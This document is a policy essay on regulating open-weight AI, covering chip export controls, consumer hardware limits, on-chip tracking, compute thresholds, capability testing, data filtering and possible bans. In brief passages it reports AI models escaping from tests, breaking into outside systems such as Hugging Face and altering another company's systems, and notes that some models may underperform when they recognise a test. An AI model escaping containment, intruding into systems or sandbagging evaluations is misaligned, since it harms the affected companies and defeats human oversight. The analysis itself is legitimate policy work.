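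CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) makes a national security case for wide access to open-weight models. Armed forces can run these models on their own secure networks and hire any qualified company to maintain them. With a closed model, they may depend on its developer for years. To avoid this kind of dependence, the US Army rejected a helicopter bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder wouldn't provide all the required technical data.

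The brief adds that outsiders can inspect open models for flaws, and that supporters expect these models to keep economic and political power from concentrating in a few companies. It quotes the Biden administration's view that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". The administration also said it was too early to tell whether the added risks outweighed the benefits.

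Some of the evidence for this position is now old. The brief cites exercises in which teams planning biological attacks did about as well without a language model as with one. Rescorla notes that models have since outperformed experts on some questions about laboratory work. The argument about military suppliers is less dated because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are.

The two sides also reason from different precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues use uranium, while the CSIS brief asks whether restricting open models would be more like the Cold War limits on exporting encryption, a technology that now protects online banking and shopping. Neither comparison fits well. Uranium is scarce and, unlike a model, can't be copied, so governments could control it for decades. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, but a model that finds software flaws can be just as useful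 for attacking others.

Pilz and colleagues suggest choosing between the two positions separately for each ability. If defenders can use better models to protect people, as they often can with software flaws, governments can let the ability spread after giving defenders a head start. If an ability strongly favours attackers, Pilz and colleagues want governments to act early to limit its spread. For a model small enough to run on a consumer device, that means acting before anyone publishes the weights.

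## Limits on consumer chips and on what devices may run

After a model's weights are public, a government can still try to limit the hardware that runs them. The tools range from export controls, which most owners never notice, to software that inspects what people do on their own computers. A good tool would stop someone who intends harm without stopping a student, a gamer or a small firm. This is hard because all of them buy the same consumer hardware.

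### How export rules separate gaming cards from data-centre chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies need a licence to export. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) explains. In simplified form:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

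A consumer card must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 to avoid the controls. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, using 4-bit numbers and assuming that the chip can skip half of them because they are zeros. Without that shortcut, the card performs 838 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, so its TPP is 2 × 838 × 4 = 6,704, which is above the threshold.

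The original controls, from October 2022, covered only chips that could also exchange data with one another very quickly, which gaming cards couldn't do. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with simpler ones that covered the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming card.

BIS treats consumer chips above the limit more leniently than data-centre chips. They can qualify for the licence exception in BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, which excludes only powerful chips "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". An exporter notifies BIS, which can allow a shipment to China or require a licence. BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* asks for a data sheet showing the chip's intended market. Each notification can name only one end user, so the process suits a sale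 to a known company better than a delivery to a chain of shops.

The distinction between consumer and data-centre chips depends partly on how the seller describes the product. The RTX 4090, a consumer card, uses the same chip design as the L40, a data-centre card.

Nvidia responded to the limit by making slower cards for China. The TPP figures below follow from the company's published speeds:

| Card | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
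|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB per second |
| RTX 4090D (for China) | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB per second |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB per second |
| RTX 5090 D (for China) | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB per second |
| RTX 5090 D V2 (for China) | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB per second |

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had threatened that if a company redesigned a chip to fit under the limit, she would control it "the very next day". But PC Gamer confirmed in April 2024 that Nvidia could still sell the RTX 4090D in China.

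TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a card can generate text for one user. The RTX 5090 D has 29% less processing performance than the RTX 5090 but reads memory just as fast, so both can produce up to 112 tokens per second with a 16 GB model. The D V2 can produce at most 84. TPP is a better guide to how well a chip can train models or serve many users at once.

### The rules as of December 2026

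BIS loosened some limits in 2026 and tightened others. In January it replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain data-centre chips to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the change covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The RTX 5090 is far below both limits. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to US customers.

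In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary abroad.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million. That equals about 1,800 RTX 5090 cards, so this part of the rule doesn't affect home computers.

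The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for US-based companies. The effect on gamers in those countries depends on whether sellers can use a licence exception for consumer cards. The rule still distinguishes consumer chips from data-centre chips, since its provisions for chip factories refer to chips designed or marketed for data centres.

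Congress may soon restrict chip exports further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The RTX 5090 gaming card also uses a Blackwell chip, so the final definition could determine whether the ban covers gaming cards.

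Export controls make it harder for a foreign company or army to gather thousands of powerful chips, but they hardly affect a harmful user acting alone. Someone in the United States can buy an RTX 5090 legally, and someone in China can buy a slower version that runs many of the same models. Gamers and small firms in restricted countries bear most of the burden, which is modest as long as they can buy the slower versions.

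### A 2024 forecast of stockpiled gaming cards

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined whether Chinese organisations could use gaming cards to get around the controls on data-centre chips. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* cited news reports that Chinese workshops were already refitting gaming cards for AI and that resellers were stockpiling them. It then simulated how many cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 in three scenarios:

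| Scenario | What the buyers do | How IAPS saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Import cards legally, but not so many that the US tightens its rules | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely work and policy on gaming cards stays the same |
| Massive investment | Spend heavily on legal imports while keeping broad access to the market | Implausible, because the US would react, but useful as an upper limit |
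| Improved enforcement | Import fewer cards legally and smuggle others | A test of what stricter policy could achieve |

A well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar.

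Gaming cards were slower than data-centre chips in large training runs. IAPS estimated that a data-centre chip would be about three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. At the 2025 ratio, a million gaming cards would match about 330,000 data-centre chips. IAPS expected that a stockpile could replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, train a model with the compute it anticipated for GPT-5. But the stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, and it wouldn't be enough to keep China at the frontier.

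The study recommended that BIS keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. It also recommended that BIS monitor shipments, require sellers to check their customers, and refuse the licence exception to blacklisted companies and for any future gaming card highly suitable for large AI work. Manufacturers could help by voiding the warranty on gaming cards used in data centres and by making the two kinds of chip more different.

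BIS has kept the distinction, and there is some new evidence of smuggling. US prosecutors accuse the head of a California technology company of smuggling over $300 million of Nvidia servers to China. The allegations name the RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 (Connor, 2026, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named*). The case fits the forecast, but the allegations are unproven and can't show how large any stockpile is.

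Gaming cards' price advantage over data-centre chips has probably shrunk. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* reports that the RTX 5090 usually costs more than $7,000. A data-centre chip would have to cost over $70,000 for the card to be less than a tenth of its price. Chinese companies can also now seek H200s legally, which gives them less reason to use gaming cards. The November rule and the bills in Congress could reverse some of that effect by making rented computing and better chips harder to get.

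The most outdated part of the IAPS forecast is its measure of danger, which was how many cards someone would need to train a model like GPT-5. By April 2026, anyone could download a small open-weight model that matched GPT-5 at its lower settings and run it on one card. A criminal therefore doesn't need a stockpile of cards, though one would still help a military programme or a company with many users.

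### Identity checks at the shop

Around the start of October 2026, the US computer chain Micro Center began checking people who bought an RTX 5090. One buyer said on Reddit, according to TechSpot, that the shop scanned their driving licence and asked them to sign a promise that the computer would never leave the United States. *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026) reports that the form also asks where the buyer will install the card. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) notes that the paperwork follows federal advice on preventing smuggling, although the government doesn't appear to require the declaration.

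Two Reddit users also said that the chain wouldn't sell the card to anyone who had bought one before. A limit like this could slow down a smuggler, who would have to recruit up to 1,000 buyers to get 1,000 cards. It wouldn't stop a harmful user who needs one card and has an identity document, but it could stop a small firm that needs four.

The promise also offers little protection once the card changes hands. TechSpot asks what happens if the buyer sells it years later and the next owner takes it abroad, or if someone steals it. A register of buyers might help investigators trace a smuggled card, but nothing in a fraudulent email identifies the card that produced it. If the checks covered every device that can run a useful model, shops would have to record the identities of millions of people, nearly all of them harmless.

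### Performance caps and Nvidia's mining limiter

A manufacturer can also make a card slower at one kind of work. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming cards. Miners earned coins by having their cards repeat one type of calculation over and over. The RTX 3060, released that February, had a limiter that detected this calculation and roughly halved the card's mining speed, while games ran normally. Nvidia later added the limiter to other new cards but not to those it had already sold.

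The limiter failed in stages. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver (the software that controls the card) without the restriction. By August 2021 a mining program could reach about 70% of full speed on the newer limited cards, and in May 2022 another program reached 100%. Hackers who broke into Nvidia's systems that year demanded that the company remove the limiter. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and that did far more to end the problem than the limiter had.

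Fifteen months of partial protection can still be useful, since a similar delay for a dangerous AI ability would give defenders more time than the current capability lag of roughly five to eight months. But mining was unusually easy to target because it used a distinctive calculation that no game needed. Many games now use AI to sharpen their images, and a model does the same kind of arithmetic for a fraudulent email as for a school essay. A cap on language models would slow students, small firms and criminals alike, and it might hurt honest users more because some legitimate work needs more compute than a harmful campaign.

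The public would also be less willing to accept an AI cap. The limiter was meant to leave more cards for gamers without affecting their games, while an AI cap would take away something many owners had paid for.

A milder option is to encourage manufacturers to sell less flexible devices. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a small tax on general-purpose chips or on features such as fast networking. More consumer devices might then be as restricted as games consoles. This could hinder stockpiling with little effect on people who only play games, but a student learning to program or a small software firm would pay the tax.

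### Location checks and licences built into chips

Other proposals would put the control inside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from ready for use to speculative. Checking a chip's location is among the more practical. A server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

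distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The taxonomy rates software versions as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips through inspections, written statements or signals of this kind. The chip industry's US trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing.

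Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a distant computer what software it is running. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software has a valid signature, then uses the key to sign a report that the distant computer can verify. Nvidia's H100 can already do this, mainly to protect customers who share a data centre. The taxonomy concludes that a version that can resist a chip owner determined to cheat still needs research, because the H100's protections don't guard against physical attack.

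A chip could also require a digital licence that an authority renews periodically. In one design, thousands of tiny security blocks each control an essential part of the chip and shut it down when the licence runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. In another design, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal speed. The taxonomy cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

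Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine several of these functions. A second processor, in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would monitor the data going in and out of the chip. It could certify how much training the chip had done, block work that broke a rule, and erase its keys if someone opened the case. Aarne and Petrie describe how rival countries could use flexHEGs, supported by chip registers and random inspections, to verify agreements on AI. Their proposal is meant for data centres, where inspectors know which building to visit and who is responsible for it.

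### Why chip controls fit homes badly

The first obstacle to limiting consumer chips is the devices people already own. Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer chips. They argue that recalling the cards already in circulation would be impractical, and that limits on new cards would achieve little because malicious people could keep using the old ones. They also expect such people to lack the weights of powerful models, because the protected data centres would keep the weights secure. That doesn't hold for weights that a developer has published, so exempting consumer chips is riskier than they suggest, although a recall would still be impractical.

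Owners also have unlimited time alone with their devices. According to the taxonomy, physical attacks on chips don't scale well, since someone has to open and probe each chip. A software bypass scales easily, as the mining limiter showed, because one person can find it and publish it for everyone. Inspections can deter cheating in data centres, but inspecting even one in 1,000 of the gaming cards sold in 2025 would mean about 45,000 home visits.

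Slow home connections weaken location checks. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the card is within 6,000 kilometres, which often isn't enough to identify the country. More precise tracking could reveal where the owner lives, but not how they are using the model. A register of owners would need an update after every second-hand sale, or the card might stop working for an honest buyer.

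Phones already use a form of remote attestation. Many Android banking apps, for example, won't run if the owner has modified the operating system. The bank can enforce this because the owner wants access to an account. A local model can run without access to anyone else's service, so attestation alone can't restrict it. A government would also have to require a licence that expires.

Such a licence could harm many innocent owners. If 100 million devices renewed their licences every month and 99.9% of renewals succeeded, the system would still lock out 100,000 devices a month by mistake. It would also create a risk of correlated failure, because an attacker who broke into it could disable all 100 million devices at once.

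### Scanning and blocking on the device

The most intrusive tools would inspect what people store or do on their devices. Apple came close to introducing one in August 2021, when it announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would convert each photo into a short code, or fingerprint, and compare it with the fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations had identified. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the account and could report it.

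Apple estimated a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account, or one mistake every 1,000 years across a billion accounts. Critics worried more about deliberate abuse. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted a version of the fingerprinting program from iPhones and produced unrelated pictures with matching fingerprints. More than 90 civil-society groups urged Apple to drop the plan, warning that governments could make it search for other material, such as political images. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, abandoned it in December 2022 and later gave reasons similar to its critics'.

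Apple never switched the system on, so nobody knows how many offenders it would have caught. Offenders could have avoided it by turning off iCloud photo storage. The episode is better evidence about public acceptance than about effectiveness, because the system met strong opposition despite its narrow purpose and very low claimed error rate.

Scanning for dangerous AI models would be harder than scanning for known photos. Fine-tuning or quantising a model changes its file, so a search for exact copies would miss the new version. Looser matching could flag lawful models that were made from the same original. Possession is also weak evidence of the owner's intent.

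A device could instead scan what its owner asks the model, but the scanner would have to classify requests by their meaning. Suppose 100 million devices each handle ten requests a day and the scanner wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. That would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day. If the scanner also caught 100 dangerous requests, 99.9% of its alarms would still be false, and someone would have to read private messages to find the dangerous ones. Chemistry students and small security firms might trigger the scanner often, and criminals could avoid it by removing it or using an older computer.

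Blocking every unapproved model would require control over all the software on the device. Console makers already have much of this control, but a PC that ran only approved programs would be of little use to a student learning to program or a firm writing its own software. Criminals could also keep using existing PCs, which can run unapproved programs.

Apple did introduce a less intrusive check, Communication Safety, which it had announced alongside the photo-scanning plan. It warns children when their phone detects nudity in a message. The analysis runs on the phone, and Apple receives no report. Phone makers could add similar checks to their built-in AI models so that the models refuse, for example, to turn an ordinary photo into a nude image. Although anyone could still install another model on a PC, the check would stop people who would misuse a built-in feature on impulse but wouldn't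 bother to set up their own model.

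## Controls on releasing and distributing models

A developer decides only once whether to publish a model's weights. Until then, the weights are stored on servers the developer controls, and a government can keep the model off every phone and PC in the world with one order to the developer. A limit on consumer hardware, by contrast, has to work on millions of devices, including those already in people's homes.

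Once a model has been published, deleting most of the copies achieves little. Even if a million people downloaded it and the authorities persuaded 99% of them to delete it, 10,000 copies would remain, and anyone with one could make more. A 16 GB model takes about 21 minutes to download at 100 Mbps and fits on a cheap memory stick.

In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model. Within about a week, someone had posted them on BitTorrent, where users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept circulating.

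A developer who withholds a model by mistake can publish it later, but a mistaken release is permanent. This favours caution when the possible harm is very large. But withholding a model also keeps it from researchers, small firms and people who want privacy, and it prevents harm only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. If ten developers could build a dangerous model and each independently had a 90% chance of withholding it, there would be about a 35% chance that all ten withheld it.

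### Compute thresholds in European and Californian law

The EU AI Act uses training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, by presuming that models trained with enough compute pose systemic risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also bases extra duties on training compute.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
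| Main duties before release | Test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce systemic risks | Publish a report on the model. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments |
| Main duties after release | Report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days |
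| Open-weight models | Exempt from some paperwork, but only if they pose no systemic risk | Same duties as closed models |

Neither law bans publishing weights or requires a licence. Some of the duties also fit open-weight models poorly, because a developer can't secure weights that anyone may download and may never hear about an incident on someone's home computer.

### Why small models fall below the thresholds

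Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of Qwen 3.8 27B, would therefore reach the European threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, and the Californian one after about 620 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion parameters, that comes to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds of the European threshold.

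Distillation makes the problem worse, because the small model gains abilities that someone else paid to develop. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But if a large model that uses 50 billion parameters per token generates a trillion tokens for a small one, this adds only 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the threshold. Also counting the compute used to train the large model would close this gap in theory, but a developer who distils a competitor's hosted model usually doesn't know how much compute that was.

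Even the large model behind a distilled, laptop-sized one may be below the European compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is the basis of R1, which DeepSeek distilled into laptop-sized versions. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on its abilities or its number of users. This is a more promising way to cover small models than lowering the threshold, which would also cover many harmless ones. But the Commission first needs evidence of what the model can do.

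### Testing for dangerous abilities

A government could instead make a developer's duties depend on tests of the model itself. Tests of an open-weight model have to assume that users will remove its safeguards. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on this assumption before publishing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the model was fine-tuned to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version was weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its own high-risk level. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

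Testing an open model after removing its safeguards shows what a malicious user would actually have. This answers the common objection that safety reviews of open models are pointless because users can strip out the safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives a less convincing answer, that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. That reply is weak because a company can still close a customer's account.

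Automated tests are fairly cheap, but finding out whether a model helps people do something dangerous requires a human trial. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task using a search engine, and a model would raise this to 10%. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few small developers could afford this for every release. A regulator could require automated tests for all models and reserve human trials for those with worrying scores.

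A test also shows only what the testers got the model to do, and some models may recognise a test and perform worse than they can. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of AISI's simulated attack, but the same weights might get further next year with software that keeps better track of the model's plan. The developer couldn't then add safeguards to the copies already in use, so the pass mark needs a safety margin, and nobody knows how large it should be.

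Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, that threshold is 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, far more than it takes to remove safeguards. Requiring tests for every modification would be impractical, so when the original developer tests the model, they have to anticipate what others will do with it.

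### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model trained to refuse a request still has the knowledge needed to answer it in its weights, and a little fine-tuning can bring that knowledge out. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about biological threats from the training data. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a program to decide which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biological text, over ten times more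 than models with safeguards added after training withstood.

That is impressive compared with ordinary safeguards, but fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly nine hours on one H100. Collecting enough of the right text would be harder for an attacker, but a capable group could do it and then share the result.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The effect grew with model size, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

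Filtering can also miss material. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

Even perfect filtering of training data can't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a local model with a search tool could recover some of what the developer left out. Filtering also suits some subjects much better than others. Few people need a phone model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. There is hardly anything to filter for fraud, because fraudulent emails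 use ordinary language.

Users may reject a filtered model. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image model released in 2022. Many users complained and kept using the previous version. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends investing in both technical safeguards and society's preparedness, which is sensible because the effect of safeguards depends heavily on users, who can choose another model.

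### The US testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that provides for voluntary testing of advanced models. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for publishing models.

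The administration wrote a framework to carry out the order but kept it private. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed what the framework covered among the unknowns. People briefed on the framework gave some details to the press. According to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

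According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told AI companies in August that they might extend the framework to open-weight models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that companies working with such models didn't know whether they could submit them. An extension might make little difference to consumer devices, because a model that fits on a gaming card is rarely state of the art, and the NSA's tests concern hacking, not fraud or fake images.

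MacCarthy argues that open models should face the same review as closed ones. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to exempt the newer model from testing.

MacCarthy also considers the framework voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse may face export controls. This pressure works much better on American companies than on Chinese ones, which publish most of the capable open models. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said companies cooperate to stay in the US government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

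### Dependence on Chinese models

American businesses use Chinese open-weight models heavily. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure covers only OpenRouter's customers and excludes people who run models privately.

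In November the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. In the foreword, their chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be even harder to trace, because developers can adapt and rename them and build them into other products.

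The companies the committees examined show how this dependence arises. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

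The comparison with Huawei is only partly apt, because a downloaded model keeps working if China stops publishing new ones, and it needn't contact its developer. Users depend on China mainly for future versions. Unwanted behaviour hidden in the weights would be a more direct danger, and running the model in America wouldn't remove it.

The chairmen also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is some of the best evidence so far that criminals use such models in serious attacks. But DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so the case doesn't show that the attacker ran the model locally.

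*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, testing them systematically, and creating an AI bill of materials (a list of the models inside a product). None of these would stop someone from downloading Qwen at home, but the bill of materials could still help device owners by showing which apps share a flawed base model.

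### China's draft export controls

China's government can stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights, which the US government can't do directly. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

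AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that China's draft export controls cover placing restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Chinese developers could probably leave existing models online but might need permission to publish new ones that contain restricted technology. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft came out.

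The draft thus restricts transfers that a developer can't reverse, but not access that it can switch off. The commerce ministry described the draft as routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

It is unclear how strictly China would use such licences. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged open source and called for AI to be secure and controllable. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected three tiers, in which developers could publish basic models freely, the most advanced would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. They also think China has strong reasons to keep publishing open models, partly because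 these help make up for its shortage of computing power. Most models small enough for consumer devices would probably fall into the free tier.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees the draft as a possible turn away from China's long-standing support for open models. Its paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers what such a turn would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI it controls. A country that relies on Chinese weights could keep its current models but might have to wait for another supplier to release better ones. Europe is exposed to this risk because the leading American models are mostly closed. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another.

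### Where export controls can work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls work "only at the right chokepoints". An obvious chokepoint is a company that still holds its weights. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A similar letter about a published model would not have affected copies already downloaded.

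The legal basis for that action is unsettled. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. The exemption for published weights has been clearer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a Biden administration rule of January 2025 that put some closed weights under export control but left out weights that anyone could download. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the rule left them out because nobody can contain weights after publication. The Commerce Department doesn't currently enforce the rule's controls on closed weights.

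An export control could instead apply before developers publish a model. But they would then have to check who was downloading it, which would end open access, as an article in Just Security points out. Like export controls on chips, the control would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Whether a ban could work

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether it could be implemented and how it would affect digital sovereignty. The answers depend on whether the government forbids developers from publishing certain models, websites and cloud companies from hosting them, or people from possessing them.

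A ban on publishing models works if the law applies to every capable developer. The United States can't order a Chinese company not to publish, so it would need China's cooperation. MacCarthy thinks such cooperation is possible for narrow dangers such as biological weapons, and that the United States would have more influence if access to its market depended on passing a safety review.

MacCarthy also defends a ban on hosting against the objection that criminals would download banned models from abroad. MacCarthy argues that they would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on rented servers, and that US law can reach both kinds of company. This argument is good for a model as large as GLM-5.2 but much weaker for a 16 GB model, which needs no rented server and which people can pass from one computer to another.

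A ban on possessing a model is the hardest to enforce, but it can make sense when the model has no lawful purpose. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, makes it an offence to possess a model designed to generate sexual images of children. If police find one on a seized computer, the owner can be prosecuted without proof that they did anything else. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a general model that could help with both homework and fraud.

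A broad ban would also take tools from defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. When the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) gives this as a reason not to ban foreign open models. A small security firm with no special access to closed models would be in the same position.

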